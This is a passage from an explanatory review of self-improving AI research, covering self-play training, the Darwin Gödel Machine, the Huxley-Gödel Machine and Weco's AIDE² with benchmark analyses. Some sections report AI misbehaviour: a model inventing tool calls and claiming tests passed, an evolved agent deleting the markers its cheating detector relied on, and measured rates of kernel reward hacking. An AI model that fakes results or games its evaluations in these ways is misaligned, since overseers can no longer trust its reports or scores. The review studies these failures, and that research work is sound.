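But most of the gain in maths came in the first round, and the fourth round undid more than a third of it. The two judges' estimates of how many labels were right differ, but both fell steeply. This is partly because the questions got harder. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right and 47% of the third round's. The challenger's reward also makes the problem worse, because it is highest when the solver's answers are evenly split, which is when a vote is least reliable. If six of ten attempts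 make the same mistake, training makes that mistake more likely.

Absolute Zero doesn't have this weakness. A fifty-step program may be hard for the model to follow, but Python runs it as reliably as a two-step one, so the reference answers stay correct as the tasks get harder.

Wrong labels don't fully explain R-Zero's decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also makes models worse.

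In their tests, R-Zero still beat Absolute Zero on maths, by 49.9% to 46.4% with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 53.7% to 52.7% with the larger one. R-Zero had trained on maths and Absolute Zero on code, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of check. The results do suggest that training with a weak check on the subject being tested can work well for a few rounds.

### Training on the work of a team

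Voting doesn't work for research reports, so *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a model judge its own work instead. Its method, MASS, uses Qwen3.6-27B to do research tasks, judge the results and design the team that does the tasks. The tasks include testing a trading strategy and predicting how proteins fit together.

The model designs a team by writing a workflow, a text that sets each subagent's role, its instructions, what it must report back, and the order in which the lead agent calls the subagents. Copies of the model then follow the workflow as a team. The model compares the result with the best one so far and uses its own criticism to write a new workflow.

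Once this search ends, the team runs the best workflow for each task 18 times. The model ranks the results, and the researchers keep the transcripts of the top 15. They delete the workflow from the lead agent's prompt and train the model on the edited transcripts, so that it learns to organise a team without instructions. The first cycle used 119 transcripts from eight tasks. The trained model then takes over all three jobs for the next cycle.

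After two cycles, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token as the original on four research benchmarks. On three research tasks held out of training, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated its work above the original model's 69.9% of the time. The model also became a better judge, with its verdicts matching those of the outside models 73% of the time at first and 93% after two cycles.

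The benchmark gains are less impressive in detail. The largest was on MLR-Bench, where the agent has to carry out a machine-learning project and write a paper. The average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10, but a missing paper counts as zero, and the number of papers finished rose from 31 of 60 to 50:

$$\frac{31}{60} \times 3.07 \approx 1.59, \qquad \frac{50}{60} \times 2.88 = 2.40$$

The finished papers scored slightly lower on average (2.88 compared with 3.07), so the whole gain came from finishing more of them, which is useful but isn't better research. The model called no subagents on this benchmark, so teamwork during the test can't explain the gain. The score fell by 2.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, both coding benchmarks, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

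Lee and colleagues also argue that training on a team's transcripts improves a model more per token than training on a single agent's. A model trained on team transcripts beat the original 68.3% of the time, compared with 64.0% for one trained on single-agent transcripts, and it used 31% fewer training tokens. But the team transcripts covered eight tasks and the single-agent ones only four. The teams also wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens per task, and the training-token figures don't include that work.

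### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and MASS rely on very different checks. Chen and colleagues rank such checks by how far one can trust them:

| Check | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker such as Lean | Covers few kinds of task |
| Running code | Test suites, Absolute Zero's use of Python | A wrong program can pass the tests |
| Learned judge | A reward model or an LLM judge | Only as good as the judge, and the model can learn to exploit it |
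| Self-assessment | R-Zero's vote, or a model's confidence in its answer | Can reward confident mistakes |

MASS falls between the last two rows, since its judge is an LLM but also the model in training.

The survey finds that self-improvement has been strongest where the checks are most reliable. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes programs and keeps those that score well in automatic tests, has found faster code for Google's own AI infrastructure. At the other extreme, one experiment had models criticise and revise their own text for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and a single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

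Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Part of it may be due to models' heavy training on maths and code, which are also the subjects with the best checks. A good check doesn't guarantee lasting improvement, either. The survey cites a study of code training in which a model's success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from a reliable test.

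### Model collapse and loss of variety

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse, a problem known as model collapse. Rare kinds of output disappear first. If 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method, a sample of 100 solutions has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a new model trained only on that sample would have no example of the method. Each generation can lose a little more this way.

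The usual reply is that models don't have to train on unfiltered output. Absolute Zero gets new information from Python in every round, and STaR discards wrong answers. The survey cites a theoretical result that models get worse if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero, and other work in which careful filtering and reliable rewards kept training stable. Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't need to be closed. Nobody has established how much outside information is needed to prevent the decline.

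A small amount of human data may help considerably. When Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled maths questions after R-Zero training, it reached 51.3%, compared with 49.0% when trained on the human questions alone. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human examples to R-Zero's loop, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives the model a search engine so that it can write and answer questions about facts it hasn't memorised.

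The tasks can also become too similar, even if each one is good. If one type of question earns a high reward, training encourages the challenger to keep generating it. Removing the penalty for similar questions lowered R-Zero's maths average after three rounds from 49.1% to 45.8%. The penalty compares wording, so it could miss two questions that use the same trick in different words.

Using separate models as challenger and solver also helped. When one model did both, its score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but that model's votes don't decide the answers.

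### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to produce answers it could already find occasionally. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of two questions. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 20% to 45%. But with 50 attempts at each question, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

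Yue and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which shares several authors with Absolute Zero. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more questions when both had many attempts. However, allowing many attempts can overstate the original models' ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time.

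MASS provides newer evidence of sharpening. After the first cycle, the trained model's work beat the original's 62.4% of the time when both received only the task. When both also received general instructions to organise a team, this fell to 53.5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the original model could already coordinate a team, and that training made it do so more often without instructions. R-Zero also improved in its third round, when about half of the labels were wrong by Gemini's count. This fits the same explanation, since a model seems unlikely to learn much new mathematics from such labels.

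By contrast, NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) reported that a small model trained for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

Sharpening existing skills can also give a model what is, for its users, a new ability. If a problem requires three skills and the model applies each one correctly 10% of the time, it succeeds on one attempt in a thousand. If training on simpler tasks raises each rate to 90%, it succeeds 73% of the time. The model can then train on the harder problem, which it couldn't do while nearly every attempt failed.

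For this to become recursive self-improvement, each round would also have to make the model better at producing the next improvement. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third, then lost 2.5. MASS did better. On the three research tasks kept out of training, the first-cycle model beat the original 53.9% of the time, and the second-cycle model beat the first-cycle one 60.8% of the time. The trained model also designed better workflows than the original, giving the better result 64% of the time when the original model carried out both models' workflows. But two cycles and three tasks are too few to show a trend. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in another survey called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, find that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet established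 self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

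## An agent that rewrites its own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and MASS all improve a model by updating its weights. The rest of an LLM agent, its scaffold, is ordinary code that a coding agent can edit. A developer can therefore ask a coding agent to improve its own scaffold, but the hard part is deciding which changes to keep.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. One part of the machine works on its task, and another searches for mathematical proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine makes a change when the search finds a proof that the change would give higher expected utility than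 leaving the code alone. It can replace any of its code this way, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better change later, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement that rules out a larger one. But it also can't make useful changes whose benefit it can't prove.

Nobody knows how to write useful axioms of this kind for an LLM agent. Suppose a coding agent considers adding a tool that runs tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how a network with billions of weights responds to the tool's description, and on which bugs people will ask the agent to fix. Agents have proved very hard theorems, such as the Navier–Stokes result, but "this tool will help" isn't a precise statement like those theorems. It is much easier to try the tool on some bugs and count how many the agent fixes.

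### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The DGM keeps this agent and its working descendants in an archive, and repeats these steps:

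1. The DGM picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request on GitHub.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child tries 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it tries another 140.
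5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

One such change was to the original editing tool, which required the model to write out the whole file again to alter one line. One parent produced a child with a command that instead replaces an exact piece of text with new text, and returns an error if the original text is missing or appears more than once. Many later improvements built on this child.

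For step 1, let $\alpha$ be the share of tasks an agent solves and $n$ the number of its children that can edit code. The chance of choosing the agent as a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. An agent that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to become the next parent. Low scorers keep a small chance, so the search can return to an early agent if later ones stop improving.

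Much of the system stays fixed. The model's weights don't change, so only the scaffold improves. People also chose the benchmark and wrote the archive's rules and o1's instructions, and the agents can't edit any of these.

### From 20% to 50%

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark later found to have flaws. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. They also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks. The score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

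Besides the better editing tools, the DGM produced a workflow in which an agent makes several attempts at a task, taking earlier ones into account, and a model chooses the best. Part of the gain may come from using more compute on each task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run.

The scores used in the search also tend to be too high, because the top scorer among dozens of agents is usually a little lucky. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that guided the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The SWE-bench score has no such correction, and its 200 tasks come from only three software projects. The o1 model also saw the hidden tests for tasks that agents had failed, so it could have suggested changes that revealed the answers to the agents. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and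 changes and found no sign of this.

OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results SWE-bench's maintainers had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. The DGM had therefore roughly caught up with human designers of open-source agents, but the best closed commercial agents were still ahead. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an audit of the SWE-bench leaderboard, found that one model's score differed by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds, about as much as the DGM's 30-point gain. It seems likely that the DGM went from a poor scaffold to a good one, and that another 30 points would have been much harder to gain.

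### What produced the gain

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In a version of the DGM where the first agent makes every change, the agents can get better at fixing bugs, but the agent editing them never improves. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full DGM, so about 60% of the improvement didn't require a better editor.

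The archive mattered even more, because without it one bad change handicaps every later agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

However, the comparison wasn't compute-matched. A SWE-bench run of the full DGM took about two weeks and cost about \$22,000, while the versions with a fixed editor or without an archive cost about \$10,000 each. One likely reason is that 51% of the full DGM's children could still edit code, compared with 33% in the two cheaper versions, and only those children go on to the longer, more expensive tests. The full DGM could then pick its winner from more candidates, which would raise the top score even if the average child were no better. Running the fixed-editor version for twice as long might have closed some of the gap, although its progress had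 already slowed. Luck is a less likely explanation on Polyglot, where three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

SICA, developed at about the same time by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*), always chooses the best agent as the parent. It ranks agents by giving half the weight to benchmark scores and a quarter each to cost and speed. In 15 iterations, which cost about \$7,000, its score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. Progress was erratic, with scores of 44%, 27% and 53% in three consecutive iterations.

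SICA gained little on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, where the model barely needs a scaffold. The first version averaged 76% on these, but o3-mini, one of the models it uses, averaged 83% by itself. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning aids in the scaffold interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

### Did the changes carry over?

The scaffold that the DGM developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved the scores of other models, from 19.0% to 59.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% for o3-mini. It scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the scaffold developed on that benchmark.

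The Polyglot scaffold transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against the first agent's 20.0%. On Polyglot, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these Polyglot gains as further evidence that the improvements generalise, but each amounts to about three of the benchmark's 225 tasks. Perhaps the DGM had mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't.

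### An agent that defeated its own test

During long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, without calling a tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for an agent that did this less. The scaffold marked every real tool call in the log, and a scoring program used these markers to detect fake calls.

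One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by improving how it detected and removed invented calls. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers, which left the scoring program with nothing to detect. The agents were told not to change the markers and could not see the scoring program's code. This kind of reward hacking happened more often when they could see it.

The highest-scoring agent from this run had cheated, and the researchers found out only by examining its code. Earlier self-modifying programs also needed people to judge them. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules and relied on its user to remove the bad ones.

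### Do better coders make better self-editors?

The DGM picks parents partly by their benchmark scores. This assumes that agents that fix more bugs are also better at improving their own code, which seems reasonable since both are programming. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption by comparing agents' scores with those of their best descendants. In the DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. Some high scorers had disappointing descendants, and some mediocre agents had very good ones.

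These weak correlations don't show that agents that code better are also better at editing themselves, because children inherit their parent's code. A high-scoring agent would tend to have high-scoring descendants even if it edited no better than the others. But each score comes from a small number of tasks, and random error makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The fixed-editor experiment is more direct evidence for the assumption, because the DGM did better when improved agents made the changes. Coding skill may well help with self-editing in general but still be a poor way to choose between two agents.

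The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent by its whole family instead. Its estimate of how promising an agent is to modify is

$$\frac{\text{tasks solved by the agent and all its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by the agent and all its descendants}}$$

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 9 of 20 each, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its children solve 13 and 15. A has the better score, but A and its children together solve 50% of their tasks, while B and its children solve 60%, so the HGM is more likely to modify B.

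This estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, even though Wang and colleagues left out that descendant's branch. It does have an advantage over the DGM's measure, since it can use the results of other descendants. For a new agent without children, the estimate is just the agent's own score.

The HGM also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing. Wang and colleagues compared it with the DGM and SICA, giving each method the same first agent and up to 800 task attempts. GPT-5 edited the code and GPT-5 mini attempted the SWE-bench tasks. From a starting score of 40%, the HGM reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. The HGM's lead over the DGM is only two tasks out of 60, but its speed advantage is clearer. The HGM used 517 hours of processor time and the DGM used 1,231, partly because the HGM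 didn't leave processors idle while slow jobs finished.

In a larger run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the HGM raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. About two-thirds of that gain carried over to 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, where the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold, scored 39.6% on those tasks with the same model, solving about one task fewer. As with the DGM, the search produced an agent that matched good human-designed ones but didn't clearly surpass them.

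In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), models that had to build agents for several benchmarks rarely matched the scaffolds people had made. A long search may also be unnecessary. In *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), an agent writes the tools it needs while it works on a task. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it solved 8.3 percentage points more than the best of three earlier self-improving agents, each of which had needed over 500 hours of preparation.

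### Changing more of the loop

In both the DGM and HGM, the editor normally sees one failed attempt at one task, so it can't easily tell a general weakness from an accident. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the editor compare several attempts. It may see one agent's attempts at two tasks, or attempts at the same task by two agents from different families. If one of those two agents succeeded, the other can copy its approach. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3% without any change to the model's weights. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model that would presumably also have done well in a simpler scaffold.

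A score of 93% leaves little room for improvement on the same test. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the PhD student Alex Iacob argues that a fixed test limits how far an agent can improve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluator improve too. In each stage of the search, one evaluator grades all the agents while the system develops rival evaluators. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that conferences accepted or rejected. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they aren't comparable with the new ones.

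One experiment on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the best agent passed 82.1% of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for an HGM-style search with a fixed evaluator. The model scored 68.8% in a plain scaffold. At high effort, the plain scaffold scored 83.0% and the evolved one 85.7%, so the better scaffold helped much less when the model reasoned for longer.

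The method also works where no direct test exists, but those results are harder to interpret. When the system evolved agents that write scientific papers, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of their papers, compared with 21.8% when the system used a fixed reviewer. The writers may have learned to please AI reviewers without doing better science. Iacob and colleagues try to prevent this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that their predecessors had accepted. The fixed examples still limit the method, since a reviewer with higher standards than the conferences could lose points for disagreeing with them.

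The DGM's instructions for diagnosing failures are fixed too, and people wrote them for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) combines the agent that does the task and the agent that edits it into one program, a hyperagent, which can rewrite both parts. The hyperagent predicted whether a conference would accept a paper with a median accuracy of 71%, compared with 59% for a version of the DGM that people had adapted to the task and 0% for the original DGM. The difference between 71% and 59% could be due to chance. All three started at 0% because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format, so the first step was just to fix the format.

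They then tested whether the editing part had improved. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot training, froze their editing part, and gave them 50 attempts to produce an agent that grades Olympiad maths solutions. The best grader had a median accuracy of 0% with the original editing part and 63% with the improved one. Transferring only the editing part gave 62%, while transferring only the task-solving part gave 10%. The improved editing parts had added useful procedures, such as recording every version's score and keeping notes on which changes had worked.

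The original editor scored 0% because the initial grader again failed on format, so this difference looks larger than it is. A human-designed grader scored 67%. When both kinds of hyperagent could keep editing themselves for 200 iterations, those with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a gap that could easily be chance. The experience gave them a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it improved their final scores.

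## Does a self-improved agent improve agents better? The AIDE² experiment

Experiments with self-editing agents, from the Darwin Gödel Machine to hyperagents, mostly measured how well the final agent did its tasks. But an agent that does its tasks better isn't necessarily better at improving agents. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this ability at Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the scaffold of an agent that does machine-learning research.

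### Two loops

In the inner loop, a research agent starts with some working code and a score to raise. The code might train a model to predict house prices. The agent writes a new version, runs it, reads the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed amount of money on tokens and computing. It then submits one version. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. This is a bi-level search because testing one change in the outer loop means running a set of searches in the inner loop.

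Both loops have the same form:

$$x_i = a\big(x_{<i},\ r^{\text{pub}}(x_{<i})\big), \qquad a_k = a^{\text{out}}\big(a_{<k},\ g(a_{<k})\big)$$

On the left, the research agent $a$ looks at its earlier solutions $x_{<i}$ and their public scores $r^{\text{pub}}$, and writes the next solution. On the right, the outer agent $a^{\text{out}}$ looks at earlier research agents and their grades $g$, and writes the next research agent.

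The grade comes from hidden scores, which the research agent never sees. In the house-price example, the public score could come from one set of houses and the hidden score from another. An agent that tries hundreds of versions may find one that happens to suit the public houses and does no better on the rest. To avoid rewarding this, the outer loop averages the hidden scores over all $T$ tasks:

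$$g(a) = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}{T}$$

where $s_t$ is the hidden score of the solution that the agent handed in for task $t$. The separation made a practical difference. About a quarter of the working rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on public scores.

The three kinds of task were training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for problems like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' scaffolds. The research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Every research agent had the same budget for a given task, so a larger budget couldn't explain a higher grade.

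### Eight days and 99 proposals

The first research agent, AIDE₀, was a pared-down version of Weco's earlier agent AIDE. Weco's staff had developed the outer agent over two years and used it in production. Over eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites, always starting from the best agent so far. The loop kept seven of them, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks, so about 60% of the gain only brought the pared-down agent up to the production agent's level. Two more complete runs kept two and four rewrites.

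The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what would happen if every rewrite were exactly as good as the first agent and grades differed only by luck. The second agent graded would have a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. A run with 99 proposals would therefore accept, on average,

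$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

useless changes. The three AIDE² runs accepted an average of 4.3. This doesn't mean that their changes were useless, because some proposals crashed and many scored far below the current best, so luck alone would probably have produced fewer records.

Luck can also inflate the gain. If each grade had a random error of 0.01, the best of 100 equally good agents would on average appear 0.025 better than the first, which is a third of the gain AIDE² reported. The outer loop chose agents by their hidden scores, so we can't tell from those scores how much of the gain was real.

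### Four outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses realistic research code. In the fourth test, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any of the selection tasks. In the table, AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the best agents after 47 and 85 proposals, and the ± figures are standard errors.

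| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ on all four, so the search found real improvements. Its results against the production agent were more mixed. AIDE₈₅ was clearly better on ALE-Bench, where even AIDE₀ had matched the production agent. The two were level on FML-Bench, and AIDE₈₅'s lead on MLE-Bench is about the size of the random error. On the weather task, AIDE₈₅ found nearly the same solution in each of its three runs, while the production agent found a comparable one at most once. This result is striking, but it comes from a single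 task.

Most of the gain also came by the halfway point. The loop accepted two more changes between AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅, but AIDE₈₅ clearly beat AIDE₄₇ only on ALE-Bench.

The new scaffold also helped other models. With a larger budget of \$20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench in AIDE₈₅, more than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored in AIDE₀ (1,796). But on MLE-Bench, the new scaffold did not clearly help Fable 5.

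### What the outer agent changed

AIDE₀ always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it wrote descended from one early draft. AIDE₈₅ instead drafts solutions under five strategies, such as a conservative one and one that rewrites the code aggressively. It usually decides which strategy to continue with an upper-confidence rule called UCB1. In its standard form, the rule picks the strategy $j$ with the highest value of

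$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the strategy's average result so far, $n$ is the total number of steps and $n_j$ is the number spent on that strategy. The second term is a bonus for strategies that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose that after 20 steps, one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 12 tries and another 0.60 over three. Their values are

$$0.70 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 20}{12}} \approx 1.41, \qquad 0.60 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 20}{3}} \approx 2.01$$

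so the agent picks the second one, because three tries are too few to rule it out. As it gathers more results, the bonus shrinks and the averages matter more. On 30% of steps, AIDE₈₅ picks a strategy at random instead, favouring those with the best single result.

AIDE₈₅ also "forks" every five steps, taking the best solution so far and continuing to develop it under a different strategy. Refining a solution further under the same strategy tends to bring diminishing gains, while starting again would discard a good solution.

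The outer loop itself never got these features. It kept building on the single best agent, much as AIDE₀ had built on its best solution. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, always choosing the top scorer as the parent worked less well than choosing parents from a varied archive, so AIDE² might have found more improvements with a broader outer search.

Another change shortened the prompts. AIDE₀ put its full history into every prompt for drafting or improving a solution, and 48 of its 300 ALE-Bench runs at the larger budget ended early because the prompt outgrew the context window. AIDE₈₅ instead used a short summary of recent solutions. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can cover more attempts.

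The summary could leave out errors that the agent would then repeat. AIDE₈₅ partly makes up for this with a memory of failures, which puts up to three recent error messages in the prompt when at least 15% of its solutions have crashed.

One of the changes was a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, it never altered the choice. They also can't tell which of the other changes produced the gains.

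The hidden scoring program for one task had a bug that made all its test cases crash if any single one failed, and AIDE₈₅ includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken test instead of exploiting it. But the patch may have raised the agent's grade without making it a better researcher. It also shows that the agent's code could affect how the hidden scoring ran, and a different patch might have used that access to inflate the grade. The outside benchmarks didn't use that task, so they don't have this problem.

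The rejected proposals included many familiar search methods, such as separate populations that occasionally exchange solutions, tournaments judged by a model, and majority votes. The outer agent repeatedly noted in its analyses that voting uses money that could pay for more attempts.

### Less reward hacking

An outer loop that selects for higher scores could produce agents that are better at gaming scores. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this by having agents speed up kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. The search hadn't used this kind of task. They showed the agent how fast its kernel ran in isolation, then put the kernel into the training of a real model and measured its speed again. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of its speedup in training, or crashed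 there.

The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the production agent. These rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases out of only 38 combinations of kernel and model, so the three-case difference between AIDE₈₅ and the production agent could easily be due to chance. Weco's July announcement reported a fall from 63% to 34%, according to the newsletter The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026).

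Srikanth and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't identify which changes reduced reward hacking. One candidate is an instruction AIDE₈₅ adds to every request for code, warning the model that a hidden test will score the solution and recommending robust approaches. The measure also doesn't distinguish a kernel that exploits the test from one that is simply fragile, so some of the decline may come from better engineering.

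### The ignition test

In the eight-day run, Weco's production agent stayed fixed and made every change to the agents being improved, much like the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent did all the editing. Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted agent becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. The run does not meet the stricter definition, which requires the improved system to make the next improvement.

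The ignition test comes closer to the stricter definition by putting an improved agent in charge of the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues ran two groups of three 50-step runs, all starting with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve. The outer agent was AIDE₄₇ in the first group and the production agent in the second. If self-improvement had made AIDE₄₇ a better improver, the first group should have ended with better research agents or reached the same grade sooner.

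The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the production agent in charge. AIDE₄₇'s group got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the other group after about 40, but results varied too much between runs for Srikanth and colleagues to claim that AIDE₄₇ was faster. They conclude only that it wasn't obviously worse at improving agents.

Tied averages don't show that the agents are equally good. If final grades varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.025 to +0.021. AIDE₄₇ could then be better by 0.02, more than a quarter of the eight-day run's total gain, or worse by a similar amount.

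A ceiling on scores may also have hidden a difference between the outer agents. Both groups finished close to the main run's 0.778, so 0.78 may be near the limit of what Gemini 3 Flash can do on these tasks with this budget. If so, two outer agents of different ability would finish with the same grade. Speed would then be the better measure, and AIDE₄₇ looked better on speed.

### Repeated and accelerating improvement

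AIDE² shows repeated improvement, since one process found several changes that together made an agent better on new tasks. For improvement to accelerate, each generation would have to be better than the last at producing the next. Suppose the first generation gains 4 points and each later gain is $\rho$ times the one before. With $\rho = 0.5$, the agent keeps improving but never gains more than 8 points in total. With $\rho = 1$, it gains 4 points every time. Improvement accelerates only if $\rho$ is above 1, and with $\rho = 1.5$ the fifth generation would gain about 20 points.

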